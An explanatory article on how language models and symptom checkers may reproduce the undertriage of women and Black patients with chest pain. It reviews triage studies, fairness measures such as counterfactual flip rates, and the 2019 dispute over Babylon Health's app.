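# How language models inherit undertriage from medical text and guidance

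## Triage, undertriage and how a model could learn it

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does this within minutes of a patient's arrival, before any blood test results are back. Undertriage is rating a patient as less urgent than their condition warrants, and overtriage is rating them as more urgent. Clinicians have undertriaged some groups more than others. In heart disease, this has especially affected younger women and Black patients. Hospitals are now piloting large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, as triage aids, and people at home ask the same models whether a symptom can wait. These models learn from human-written text and sometimes from nurses' decisions, so they may have learned to undertriage too.

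### A woman of 48 with chest pressure

When a 48-year-old woman walks into a US emergency department with chest pressure, nausea, and a normal pulse and blood pressure, the nurse will very probably rate her on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (resuscitate now) to 5 (not urgent). According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the ESI.

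The nurse asks four questions in order. The first is whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention immediately, which would make her level 1. The second is whether her situation is high-risk, so that she could soon get worse, which would make her level 2. If neither applies, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource (such as blood tests, imaging or intravenous drugs) the patient will need before a doctor can admit her or send her home. Two or more makes level 3, one makes level 4 and none makes level 5. The last question concerns vital signs, and the nurse reconsiders the level if the patient has a fast pulse or a low oxygen reading.

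The association's examples of level 2 include active chest pain that raises suspicion of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. The term covers both heart attack (myocardial infarction) and unstable angina. The woman's rating therefore depends on whether the nurse suspects a heart problem. The association warns that cardiac patients may have nausea, fatigue or weakness instead of the classic pain, and it asks nurses to pay close attention to female patients. A nurse who suspects reflux or anxiety instead will go on to count the tests the woman needs and rate her 3 or 4.

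ESI orders the queue but, unlike other scales, sets no time limits. Australia's health statistics agency, AIHW, counts an "urgent" patient as seen on time only if care starts within 30 minutes. *Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department* (2026) describes one country's adaptation of ESI that does include time limits. In *Does Practice Match Protocol?* (2024), Tsige, Nasir and colleagues measured actual waits under the US scale for 126 pairs of patients at one New York hospital.

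| ESI level | What would put the woman there | Median minutes from triage to clinician, Tsige and colleagues | Maximum wait in the national adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chest pain with dangerously low blood pressure | 19.5 (4 patients) | None: immediate |
| 2 | Chest pressure that the nurse suspects is cardiac | 35.5 (92 patients) | 10 minutes |
| 3 | No cardiac suspicion; blood tests and a chest X-ray expected | 60.5 (92 patients) | 60 minutes |
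| 4 | No cardiac suspicion; one test expected | 27 and 41 (two groups of 15) | 120 minutes |
| 5 | An antacid tablet and discharge | No patients | 240 minutes |

Only the figures for levels 2 and 3 are based on enough patients to be reliable, and even between those levels, the level 3 patient saw a clinician before the level 2 patient in about a third of pairs. *Racial Disparities in Door-to-Clinician Time for Cardiac Chest Pain* (Awad, Raju and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference among 3,925 patients at a Salt Lake City hospital whose chest pain proved to be cardiac. Nurses had put 60.4% of them at level 3, and those patients waited nearly five times as long as the ones at level 2, though the confidence interval is wide (1.9 to 12.9 times).

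An hour's delay matters because, during an infarction, a clot blocks a coronary artery and the muscle beyond it begins to die from lack of oxygen. Reopening the artery stops the loss, but dead muscle does not grow back. Medical Xpress (2022) quoted the cardiologist Harmony Reynolds as saying, "Minutes count when someone has a heart attack." An electrocardiogram (ECG) within ten minutes of arrival can correct a triage rating that is too low, because an abnormal tracing moves the patient to level 2 whatever the nurse first thought. But a nurse who does not suspect a heart problem has less reason to order an ECG, and a person asking a chatbot at home does not have one. A chatbot's equivalent of a low rating is advice to book an appointment next week.

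Human triage ratings also differ between patient groups at the boundary between levels 2 and 3. In *Patient Demographic Factors in Emergency Department Triage Acuity and Care Timeliness* (2026), a conference abstract on 5,788 adults with chest pain, women had 0.88 times the odds of a level 2 rating that men had, and Black patients had 0.91 times the odds that White patients had. The interval for women, 0.78 to 0.99, ends just below 1, which would mean no difference. The gap between women and men is wider in Healio's *Women, Black adults wait longer for ED treatment of chest pain* (2022), where 19.1% of women with chest pain got an emergent rating, compared with 23.3% of men, and women waited an average of 48 minutes, compared with 37 for men.

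### Three ways in

A language model could take on that pattern in pretraining, in fine-tuning, or from the text in its prompt.

In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the word that comes next. Nobody labels any of the text as triage. The model learns which words tend to follow which. If most infarctions in textbooks and case reports occur in men past sixty, then "a man of 62 with chest pressure" will raise the probability of "infarction" more than "a woman of 48 with chest pressure" does, and the model may continue the woman's description with "anxiety" or "reflux". These probabilities reflect how often people wrote something, which can differ from the base rate, meaning how common a condition is in a group before anyone considers a symptom, because writers like to describe classic or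 strange cases. The difference the model learns can also be roughly right, since infarction is rarer in women of 48 than in men of 48.

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, in this case past triage decisions. The model receives a nurse's note and the vital signs and produces a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters whenever that score differs from the nurse's. The procedure doesn't specify which parts of the record should count. If nurses tended to give women a 3 where men with the same note got a 2, using the patient's sex will reduce the model's error, so the model will learn to use it. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model this way on records from Bordeaux, France, to identify the nurses' habits from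 its scores.

Recorded triage scores reflect more than prejudice. The Emergency Nurses Association complains that nurses in crowded departments have rated patients by the number of free beds. Nurses also use information that never reaches the written record. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of five language models, lists some of what its written cases leave out, including how the patient looks and breathes, whether she can walk, and what the ambulance crew reported. Suppose that men with chest pain arrive grey and sweating more often than women with chest pain do, and that nurses rate them as more urgent for this reason but don't record these signs. Sex is then the best proxy for the signs that the model has, so it will rate a woman as less urgent than a man even when she is sweating just as hard.

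The prompt, the text a model receives along with the question, can also lead to undertriage. A hospital may paste its chest pain protocol into the prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the model keeps nothing afterwards, but it produces the answer that is most probable given that protocol. If the protocol reserves level 2 for crushing pain that spreads to the left arm, a model that follows it exactly will give the woman with pressure and nausea a 3, even if its training didn't bias it against her. Official teaching material has had similar faults. The association concedes that some practice cases in the previous edition of its handbook reinforced bias, particularly about sepsis and anxiety. The current edition, with its advice about female patients, might have the opposite effect on a model.

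The route by which a model learns to undertriage affects how it can be fixed. A hospital can quickly rewrite a protocol, and it can retrain a model on better scores if it has any, but it depends on the developer to change pretraining. Outsiders can't easily tell which route is responsible in a commercial chatbot, because the model has gone through pretraining and several rounds of fine-tuning, and often has hidden instructions from its developer too. Experiments can separate the routes to some extent. Guerra-Adames and colleagues compared a model that had general pretraining with one trained only on the hospital's own records. Young and Matthews tested the same models on the same vignettes (short written patient cases) under four different prompts.

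### When is a rating too low?

Calling a rating undertriage requires knowing the right rating, and Guerra-Adames and colleagues point out that emergency medicine has no gold standard for this. Researchers instead use the nurse's recorded score, the patient's later course, or a comparison of two versions of the same case.

The recorded score is the most convenient standard because hospitals hold hundreds of thousands of them. Young and Matthews count a model's rating as undertriage whenever its number is higher, meaning less urgent, than the nurse's. They note that this measures disagreement and is not based on what happened to the patient. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses chose the correct ESI level 59% of the time, and their errors may tend in one direction. If the nurse gave the 48-year-old woman a 3 out of bias, a model that also gives her a 3 agrees perfectly,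 while a model that gives her a 2 has "overtriaged" her. Agreement with recorded scores therefore shows only how closely a model reproduces nurses' ratings.

The obvious alternative is to judge a triage level by what later happened to the patient. For *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) had emergency physicians and nurses agree, for each ESI level, which later events would show that the level was too low or too high. For a patient at level 3, admission to the catheterization unit, where cardiologists reopen arteries, means the level was too low, and use of fewer than two kinds of resource means it was too high. They applied these rules to 5.3 million visits at 21 Californian hospitals and found undertriage in 3.3% and overtriage in 28.9%. Black patients had 1.18 times the risk of undertriage that White patients had. Women had 0.81 times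 the risk that men had, which conflicts with the chest pain figures above.

Part of the reason is probably that Sax and colleagues included every complaint, from sprains to strokes. But they also judged triage by the care a patient got, which can differ from the care she needed. If the nurse rates the woman of 48 at level 3 and a doctor then finds the infarction and sends her to the catheterization unit, that counts as undertriage. If the doctor instead orders one ECG, misreads it and sends her home with an antacid, she has used one resource, so under the rules her level 3 counts as *over*triage, even if she dies that night. If clinicians miss more infarctions in women, this measure will make the triage of women look better than it was. Following patients after discharge partly corrects this, but it still relies on hindsight, since a patient can deteriorate an hour after a nurse made a reasonable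 call.

The remaining yardstick does without a right answer. A counterfactual pair is two versions of one vignette that differ only in a personal attribute such as sex or race. Young and Matthews made 9,346 of them from the records of a Boston hospital, changing the patient's sex and first name and leaving the complaint, vital signs, history and medicines alone. They dropped cases such as pregnancy, where the change would make no sense. Two numbers then describe a model's behavior. Let *N* be the number of pairs, *n*<sub>F</sub> the number in which the female version gets the less urgent score, and *n*<sub>M</sub> the number in which the male version does:

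$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{n_F + n_M}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{female-to-male undertriage ratio} = \frac{n_F}{n_M}$$

If 1,000 pairs yield 80 in which the woman fares worse and 40 in which the man does, the flip rate is 12% and the ratio is 2. Both numbers are needed, because two flips against one would also give a ratio of 2, and a model that flips in 40% of pairs with a ratio near 1 is scoring erratically without consistently disadvantaging either sex. Some flips are noise, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. Young and Matthews ran 500 vignettes twice through one model and found that 0.4% of the scores changed. They had decided in advance to take flips seriously only above 5%.

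Because the clinical content is identical, flips well above the noise show that the changed attribute moved the score, but not which version was right. If the man gets a 2 and the woman a 3, the model may have undertriaged her or overtriaged him, and many triage systems deliberately accept some overtriage as a safety margin. Real differences in illness between the sexes could still explain some flips, because a model trained on records in which men were sicker may have learned to treat sex as a sign of risk, and would do so in every pair. Guerra-Adames and colleagues argue that such differences cannot explain their flips, since both versions describe the same case, but that seems to rule out only differences between the patients being compared. Whether a model should use sex this way is a medical question. Infarction is less common in women of 48, but level 2 requires only reasonable suspicion,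 which chest pressure with nausea justifies in either sex, so a real difference in probability need not change the level.

Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. In the audit by Young and Matthews, when DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the man and woman in a pair differently, it rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man. Yet men and women it placed at the same triage level were admitted to hospital at nearly equal rates.

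When a model rates the 48-year-old woman a 3 and an otherwise identical man a 2, there are three possible explanations. The model may be copying the human pattern, in which case it should undertriage the same groups of people, with the same complaints, as hospitals do. It may be making an error of its own that would not be expected from nurses' habits, such as undertriaging men or changing its answer for no clinical reason. Or it may be following a real difference in risk, in which case men and women with the same rating should turn out to be about equally sick. The flip rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and testing the first requires knowing which patients hospitals have missed.

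## Heart attacks missed in emergency departments

Emergency departments rarely learn which heart attacks they missed, because the patients have gone home. Finding these cases requires following patients after discharge, as Pope, Aufderheide and colleagues did in *Missed diagnoses of acute cardiac ischemia in the emergency department* (2000). The study covered 10,689 patients who came to ten US hospitals with chest pain or other symptoms of a possible heart problem. According to Jonathan Abrams's commentary *Failure to Admit Chest Pain Patients with Acute Ischemia*, the patients came between May and December 1993, and the hospitals asked everyone they discharged to return one to three days later for another ECG and a blood test for an enzyme that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Follow-up reached 99% of patients, so the count of missed cases includes people who might never have come back on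 their own.

Of these patients, 17% turned out to have acute coronary syndrome, 889 with an infarction and 966 with unstable angina, in which a narrowed artery deprives the heart muscle of blood without yet killing it. Doctors sent home 19 of the 889 (2.1%) and 22 of the 966 (2.3%). One of the ten hospitals missed 11.1% of its infarctions. Among the patients with missed infarctions, 53% had a normal or nearly normal ECG.

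Sending patients home with an infarction was probably dangerous, but only 19 were discharged, too few to be sure. After risk adjustment, 9.8% of the discharged patients died within 30 days, compared with 5.5% of those in hospital. The mortality ratio was 1.9, with a confidence interval of 0.7 to 5.2.

### Forty-one patients

Among patients with acute coronary syndrome, Pope and colleagues estimated that the odds ratio for being sent home was 6.7 for women under 55 and 2.2 for nonwhite patients, after adjusting for other factors. An odds ratio compares two groups' odds, here the number of patients discharged divided by the number kept. Patients whose main complaint was shortness of breath also went home more often (2.7), as did those with a normal or unclear ECG (3.3).

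These estimates are based on 41 missed diagnoses. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, is 1.1 to 4.3 for nonwhite patients and 1.4 to 32.5 for younger women. Younger women's odds of a missed diagnosis may therefore have been slightly higher or more than thirty times as high.

It may seem odd that a study of 10,689 people can be so imprecise, but the width of the interval depends mostly on the rarest events. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of women whom doctors sent home and kept, and *c* and *d* the same numbers for men. The standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is then approximately

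$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{d}}$$

and the interval runs from the odds ratio divided by $e^{1.96\,\text{SE}}$ to the odds ratio multiplied by it. Take an invented case with 250 younger women and 250 younger men, all with acute coronary syndrome, where doctors send home ten of the women and two of the men. The odds ratio is 5.2. The 240 women and 248 men who stayed add almost nothing under the root, while the two men who went home add a half, and the interval runs from 1.1 to 23.8. If the doctors had sent home just one more man, the odds ratio would fall to 3.4 and the interval would run from 0.9 to 12.6, which includes 1.

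The published interval for younger women implies a standard error of about 0.8. A single count of two would account for most of that, but adjusting for other variables also widens an interval, so the smallest actual count may have been higher. Pope and colleagues therefore have fair evidence that doctors sent younger women home more often, but very poor evidence of how much more often.

For infarction alone, the study reports only two predictors. Nonwhite patients had 4.5 times the odds of being sent home (1.8 to 11.8), and patients with a normal or unclear ECG had 7.7 times the odds. The figure for younger women comes from infarction and unstable angina combined. Abrams reports that 5.8% of Black patients with infarction were missed, compared with 1.2% of white patients. If nearly everyone in the sample was Black or white, that is about ten missed Black patients and nine missed white patients.

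Wrongly sending a patient home is also a different error from undertriage. Pope and colleagues recorded the final decision, and a patient the nurse had rated 2 could still go home with the wrong diagnosis. With a chatbot the two errors become the same, because its advice serves as both the rating and the discharge decision.

In 2007, hospitals in nine US states admitted 111,973 adults with a heart attack. Hospital records show that 993 of them (0.9%) had visited an emergency department with chest pain or a heart condition in the previous week and gone home, and these are probable misses. Black patients had 1.31 times the odds of a probable miss that white patients had, and patients of 75 or older had about half the odds of patients under 45. Men and women had nearly the same odds (0.99). The odds differed more by hospital than by race, age or sex, since departments with a catheterization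 laboratory had about a fifth of the odds of those without one.

That method counts a visit as a miss only if the first doctor recorded chest pain or a heart condition. Another 434 people had gone home in the week before their infarction with some other diagnosis, such as abdominal pain, lung disease or an esophageal disorder. Some of those visits will have been unrelated to the heart. But if doctors mistake infarctions for reflux more often in women than in men, the method could undercount women's missed infarctions in particular. It also leaves out anyone who died at home. Because the analysis estimated the effects of age and sex separately, it cannot show whether younger women fared worse than younger men.

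### Ratings and waits

In *Sex differences in in-hospital mortality following a first acute myocardial infarction*, Mnatzaganian, Braitberg and colleagues (2016) studied the triage of 4,859 patients whom doctors diagnosed with a first heart attack at three emergency departments in Victoria, Australia, between 2008 and 2014. Women waited an average of 63 minutes to see a doctor, compared with 43 for men. Nurses were also less likely to give women one of the two most urgent ratings.

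| | Men, 50 or younger | Women, 50 or younger | Men, over 50 | Women, over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 647 | 175 | 2,646 | 1,391 |
| Average age | 43.4 | 43.6 | 67.9 | 73.8 |
| Chest pain as main complaint | 86.2% | 84.0% | 80.1% | 71.2% |
| One of the two most urgent ratings | 77.1% | 65.1% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Average minutes to a doctor | 31 | 49 | 46 | 65 |

Among patients over 50, the women were six years older than the men and had chest pain less often, which could account for some of the gap in ratings. Among younger patients, men and women were the same age and nearly equally likely to have chest pain, yet the gap in ratings was still 12 percentage points and the women waited 18 minutes longer. Later arrival might explain some of this gap, since only 10% of the younger women arrived within an hour of their first symptoms, against 21% of the men, and a nurse may find pain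 that has lasted all day less alarming. The sample also excludes any woman whose heart attack doctors missed altogether. The longer wait may not have led to more deaths, since the time to see a doctor did not predict death in hospital after adjustment.

Healio's report that US women waited longer draws on a national survey of adults aged 18 to 55. According to American Heart Association News' *Women and Black adults wait longer to be seen in the ER* (2022), researchers used 4,152 records to represent nearly 30 million visits. Hospitals admitted 17.9% of the men and 12.4% of the women. TCTMD's *Acute MI Workup in Emergency Departments Varies by Sex and Race* adds that the gaps between men and women in triage ratings and ECGs disappeared after adjustment for clinical features, but women still waited longer and hospitals still admitted them less often.

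People of color, most of them Black, also waited longer in that survey. Women of color waited 58 minutes and white women 43, while men of color waited 44 minutes and white men 34. Yet after adjustment there was no racial difference in triage level, in ECGs or in tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The delay seems to have arisen after the nurse rated the patient. Harmony Reynolds, the senior investigator, suggested that it might reflect the resources available, but called this only a hypothesis. If the delay did arise after triage, a model trained to copy nurses' scores would not learn this disparity, because the scores do not contain it.

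Results from single hospitals vary. Sanders, DeVon and Hendrix (2016), in *Accuracy in Emergency Department Triage for Symptoms of AMI*, found that nurses rated 54% of 286 patients correctly, and that the patient's race helped predict whether the rating was correct. In Salt Lake City, Awad and colleagues found that Hispanic patients with cardiac chest pain waited 3.3 minutes longer than white patients, with no reliable difference for Black patients or between the sexes. But they adjusted for triage level, so a woman wrongly put at level 3 is compared with other level 3 patients, and the delay caused by that error doesn't show up. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department*, which covers more than 30,000 visits of all kinds in Jerusalem, reports no meaningful difference in how soon men and women reached triage.

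### Lower risk as an explanation

Correct judgments of risk could explain much of this. If women with chest pain have infarctions less often than men do, a nurse who judges risk correctly will rate women as less urgent on average, and doctors will test and admit fewer of them. The cardiologist C. Noel Bairey Merz, who did not work on the US survey, told TCTMD that without data on outcomes, the women's longer waits might have been appropriate care. Only 1.4% of the adults in the survey had an infarction, too few to compare by sex or race.

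In larger samples, women's risk is lower than men's. ReachMD's *Sex Differences in Acute Chest Pain Care in a US ED Cohort* (2026) summarizes results for 40,979 adults who came to 25 emergency departments with chest pain in 2021. *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2026) links hospital, laboratory and death records for 64,404 patients in Western Australia. *Sex and race differences in the performance of the European Society of Cardiology 0/1-h algorithm* covers 1,422 US patients, and *Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes* covers urgent primary care in the Netherlands.

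| Source | Outcome | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachMD | Death or infarction within 30 days | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| Stewart and colleagues | Death or acute coronary syndrome within 30 days | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| *Sex and race differences* | Cardiac death or infarction within 30 days | 8.7% | 16.4% |
| *Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes* | Acute coronary syndrome | 5.4% | 8.5% |

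In the 2021 cohort, women's odds of death or infarction were still 35% lower than men's after adjustment for risk factors and the first troponin result (odds ratio 0.65, interval 0.57 to 0.74). Hospitals admitted 30.2% of the women and 36.0% of the men, and gave stress tests or artery imaging to 14.9% of the women and 19.6% of the men. After adjustment, women's odds of admission and of testing were each only 7% lower than men's, so the lower rates of admission and testing do not look like neglect.

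The cohort has limits, though. It comes from a North Carolina registry that Ashburn, Snavely and colleagues (2026) describe in *Age Differences in Acute Chest Pain Care in a Multisite US Cohort*. The registry includes only patients whose clinicians ordered a troponin test, so it may leave out women whose symptoms were put down to anxiety. It also excludes ST-elevation infarctions, the kind that shows most clearly on an ECG. Of the 14,421 patients aged 45 or younger, only 108 (0.8%) died or had an infarction within 30 days, so the registry provides little evidence about younger women who had one.

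Men and women with the same risk score can differ in risk. Physician's Weekly reports results from emergency departments that used the HEART score, which is based on history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. Doctors admitted or stress-tested 18.8% of women and 22.8% of men with low scores, and 74.1% of women and 74.4% of men with high scores. But men had a higher risk of major cardiac events at every score level, so the difference in care at low scores may have been justified.

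### A fair rule that misses more people in one group

An invented example shows the extent to which lower risk can explain missed infarctions. Two groups, each of 10,000 people, come to a hospital with chest pain. In each group, 1,000 people look alarming and have a 20% risk of infarction. The other 9,000 look less alarming, and their risk is 2% in group A and 0.5% in group B. The hospital estimates each person's risk exactly and tests everyone whose risk is above 1%.

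| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Infarctions among the 1,000 who look alarming | 200 | 200 |
| Infarctions among the other 9,000 | 180 | 45 |
| People tested | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Infarctions missed | 0 of 380 | 45 of 245 (18%) |

The hospital treats people with equal risk equally, yet it misses no infarctions in group A and almost a fifth of those in group B. It could find the 45 it misses by testing 9,000 more people, which is 200 tests for each infarction. Among the less alarming patients in group A, it needs only 50 tests for each infarction.

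The size and direction of the gap depend on the testing threshold. If the hospital tests only people whose risk is above 3%, it will test 1,000 in each group and miss 180 of 380 infarctions in group A (47%) and 45 of 245 in group B (18%). Group A now has the higher miss rate, although nobody's risk has changed. A higher miss rate therefore does not prove prejudice, and a lower base rate does not always lead to more misses.

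The hospital's estimates may also be wrong, because they come from its own diagnoses. Suppose the true risk for the 9,000 in group B is 1.5%, but doctors diagnose only a third of their infarctions because they rarely test these patients. The records will then show a risk of 0.5%, so the 1% rule will exclude these patients from testing. The hospital will believe it is missing 45 of 245 infarctions when it is missing 135 of 335 (40%). A language model that learned the risk from those records would underestimate it too.

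### What lower risk leaves unexplained

If nurses undertriage women, women should turn out to be sicker than men who got the same rating. Stewart and colleagues found the opposite. Among patients in category 2 of the Australasian scale, where 1 is the most urgent, 9.4% of men and 4.6% of women died or had acute coronary syndrome within 30 days. In category 3, the figures were 2.5% and 1.4%. Women got less urgent ratings than men of similar age and medical history, but they also had fewer events. This check has the same weakness as the invented hospital's records, because an undiagnosed infarction counts only if the patient died.

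Stewart and colleagues also compared 1,213 men and 1,213 women, matched for age and medical history, who all died or had acute coronary syndrome within 30 days. Triage ratings did not differ significantly between the sexes. Nurses put 44 of the women and 28 of the men in category 3 or 4, a difference that could be chance but fits the familiar pattern of women being rated as less urgent.

Triage at a US hospital followed a similar pattern for sex but a different one for race. Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues (2023), in *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints*, analyzed 297,355 visits to a department where nurses assigned patients to areas by how urgently they needed care. Men with chest pain had 1.55 times women's odds of going straight to the high-acuity area. But among the chest pain patients who ended up there, women were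 no more likely than men to have first been sent to a less urgent area, so the nurses don't seem to have underestimated women's needs more than men's.

The nurses seem to have underestimated Black patients' needs. Black patients with chest pain had 0.77 times white patients' odds of going straight to the high-acuity area, and among those who ended up there, they had 1.68 times the odds of having started in a less urgent one (1.25 to 2.26). There was no such difference for fever or low blood pressure, which staff can measure, and every patient with a stroke alert or an ST-elevation infarction went straight to the high-acuity area under a protocol. The racial gap appeared for complaints such as pain and breathlessness, where the nurse has to judge the patient's own account.

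Lower risk could explain this gap only if Black patients with chest pain had serious causes less often than white patients did. *Sex and race differences* reports that cardiac death or infarction followed in 11.2% of nonwhite patients and 14.0% of white patients. This difference could be due to chance and is much smaller than the one between men and women. Merz told TCTMD that Black men are at higher risk of heart attack than white men, and therefore doubted that all of Black men's longer waits were appropriate.

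All 4,859 patients in Victoria had an infarction, so a lower rate of infarction among women cannot by itself explain why the women waited longer. But the nurses did not yet know the diagnosis, so the lower rate could still have influenced them. A nurse might give a 43-year-old woman who is having an infarction a less urgent rating because most women her age with chest pain are not having one.

But the gap between men and women persisted after doctors had diagnosed an infarction, when the base rate no longer matters. Among patients with chest pain, 79.0% of men and 70.1% of women aged 50 or younger went on to a coronary or intensive care unit, as did 74.6% of men and 67.0% of women over 50. Mnatzaganian and colleagues did not adjust for the type or size of the infarction, so some women may have had milder ones. But on ordinary medical wards, women's odds of dying were 1.89 times men's after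 adjustment for age, symptoms and other factors, which is hard to reconcile with milder disease.

The American College of Cardiology's *Sex Differences in Acute Chest Pain Care* (2023) summarizes a study of people in Victoria who called an ambulance for chest pain. The women were less likely than the men to have cardiovascular disease, but they faced delays before and after reaching hospital, and those with ST-elevation infarctions had worse outcomes than men.

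TCTMD also describes 2019 research on patients with infarctions. Women had a higher risk of death than men when their emergency physician was male, but the risks were similar when the physician was female. A lower base rate among women cannot explain this difference between physicians unless the male physicians saw sicker women.

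## Symptom checkers before language models

A symptom checker is a website or app that asks a person questions about a complaint and gives a list of possible causes, advice on how soon to seek care, or both. These programs were in wide use years before chatbots built on language models. A nurse may allow for women's lower rate of heart attacks in her head, but some symptom checkers store the figure in a table, where it can be looked up. One symptom checker became the subject of a public dispute in Britain over women with chest pain.

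### Questions, points and probabilities

The older kind of symptom checker is a scored questionnaire. *Sorting out symptoms* (Middleton, Butt et al., 2016) describes the first one made by Babylon Health, a London company. The user picks a part of the body and answers about ten or twelve multiple-choice questions. Some answers raise or lower a running total by a number of points that clinicians chose. Others report red flags, which are symptoms or combinations of symptoms, such as chest pain with shortness of breath, that lead straight to emergency care whatever the total. At the end, the program shows the most urgent outcome that any answer has triggered. Because each outcome is set by a rule, Babylon's staff could trace a piece of advice back to the rule behind it. They also wanted to avoid excessive caution, and gave the example of a rival checker that sent every user to an emergency department.

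By 2018 Babylon had built a second kind, which calculates the probability of each disease. Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, explain that its starting probabilities came from epidemiological data where these existed, and that doctors estimated how often each disease causes each symptom. The program then combines the two by Bayes' rule:

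$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{symptoms}) \propto P(\text{disease}) \times P(\text{symptoms} \mid \text{disease})$$

The first term on the right is the base rate, which can differ between men and women. The paper only briefly summarizes the system and does not include the probabilities, so the figures below are invented. They describe a man and a woman, both 60, with sudden chest pain and nausea, and a checker that recognizes only three causes.

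| Cause | Cases a year per 1,000 men | Cases a year per 1,000 women | Share of cases with these symptoms | Probability for the man | Probability for the woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 8 | 4 | 40% | 48% | 23% |
| Panic attack | 20 | 40 | 10% | 30% | 56% |
| Gastritis | 30 | 30 | 5% | 22% | 21% |

The man's figure for heart attack is 8 × 0.4 = 3.2, out of a total of 6.7 for all three causes. The symptoms count equally for both patients, but the most likely cause is a heart attack for him and a panic attack for her. Women's lower rate of heart attacks explains only part of the drop in probability from him to her. If women had panic attacks as rarely as men, her probability of a heart attack would be 31%. Women's higher rate of panic attacks lowers it by another eight points, although that rate has nothing to do with her heart.

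Probability alone does not settle the advice. Babylon's program chose among six actions, from calling an ambulance to self-care, by weighing the probability of each disease against the harm it would do under each action. It picked the action with the least expected harm, with a penalty for overtriage, and red-flag rules could override the result. Reduced to two actions, with *p* the probability of a heart attack, *H* the harm of keeping a heart attack at home and *C* the cost of a needless trip to hospital, the program sends the patient in when

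$$\frac{C}{H} < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the invented patients, the right-hand side is 0.91 for the man and 0.29 for the woman. The program would send him to hospital and keep her at home only if its designers thought a wasted trip at least 29% as bad as a heart attack left at home, and few doctors would accept that judgment. At lower probabilities, a much smaller penalty has the same effect. If a checker took *p* from the 30-day event rates of the chest pain patients in Western Australia (9.2% for men and 4.4% for women), it would send the men to hospital and keep the women at home for any penalty between about 5% and 10% of *H*.

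The list a user sees also depends on a threshold. Razzaki and colleagues write that a condition appears only if it passes a threshold based on its probability and severity, and that raising the threshold gives shorter lists that leave out more of the true causes. When they shortened the lists, the two in-house family doctors rating them gave much better marks. In the invented case, a 25% threshold would keep heart attack on the man's list but remove it from the woman's.

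### One pair of smokers

In September 2019 a hospital doctor who posted on Twitter as "Dr. Murphy" entered the same heart symptoms into Babylon's app twice, once for a man and once for a woman. According to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019), people had used the checker more than 1.7 million times, and Babylon ran one of the largest family practices in England's National Health Service (NHS). Accounts of the test differ in detail. Sharkey's *A GP App Endorsed By The NHS Has Been Criticised* repeats the version in The Times, and Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health fires back at critic @DrMurphy11* gives another.

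| Account | What the doctor entered | Result for the woman | Result for the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undark | Smoker of 59, sudden chest pain and nausea | Depression or a panic attack | Serious heart problems as well; emergency department or ambulance |
| Sharkey | Smoker of 60, sudden chest pain and nausea | Panic attack or inflammation; family doctor within six hours if symptoms last | Suspected heart attack; emergency department |
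| Telecare Aware | Identical cardiac symptoms | Panic attack; family doctor in six hours | Heart attack; emergency department |

The ages may differ because the doctor ran the test more than once, or because a reporter rounded up. All three accounts agree that the man's result included a heart attack and the woman's did not, and those that report the woman's advice agree on the six hours. A single counterfactual pair cannot yield a flip rate. But six hours is a long time to wait with a possible heart attack, and a smoker of about 60 with sudden chest pain and nausea needs an ECG whatever their sex, so the woman's advice looks like undertriage and the man's looks right.

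Babylon responded in a blog post, quoted in The Guardian's *Calm down dear, it's only an aneurysm*, that the app gave its answers on "the basis of probability", that women's risk of coronary heart disease differed from men's, and that women were almost twice as likely as men to have an anxiety disorder. Sharkey quotes the company as adding that the checker was not a diagnostic tool and was "not designed to highlight an unlikely and worst-case scenario".

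The statistics in this defense are plausible, and they work the same way as those in the invented table. But they justify only the order of the woman's list, not the advice beneath it. Razzaki and colleagues had described a triage function that weighs how much harm a disease could do, and so takes unlikely but dangerous causes seriously. If the program worked as they described, its harm values, its penalty for overtriage or its red-flag rules allowed a six-hour wait for a woman with these symptoms, and Babylon's statistics on anxiety don't explain why.

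The rates may not have suited the patient either. Anxiety disorders are long-term conditions that often affect younger people, so their frequency among all women is a poor guide to how often *sudden* chest pain in a 60-year-old smoker is a panic attack. The table's rate of heart attacks in women may also be too low if it comes from records that leave out missed cases.

In another of the doctor's tests, which Sharkey cites from the newspaper iNews, the app named osteoporosis, a thinning of the bones, as a moderately likely cause of a fictional woman's new breast lump. A Babylon spokesperson defended this result too, saying that statistical data showed osteoporosis was the issue most likely to need attention. Osteoporosis is common in older women, but it does not cause breast lumps. The app seems to have given more weight to the base rate of osteoporosis than to the one symptom the user had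 entered.

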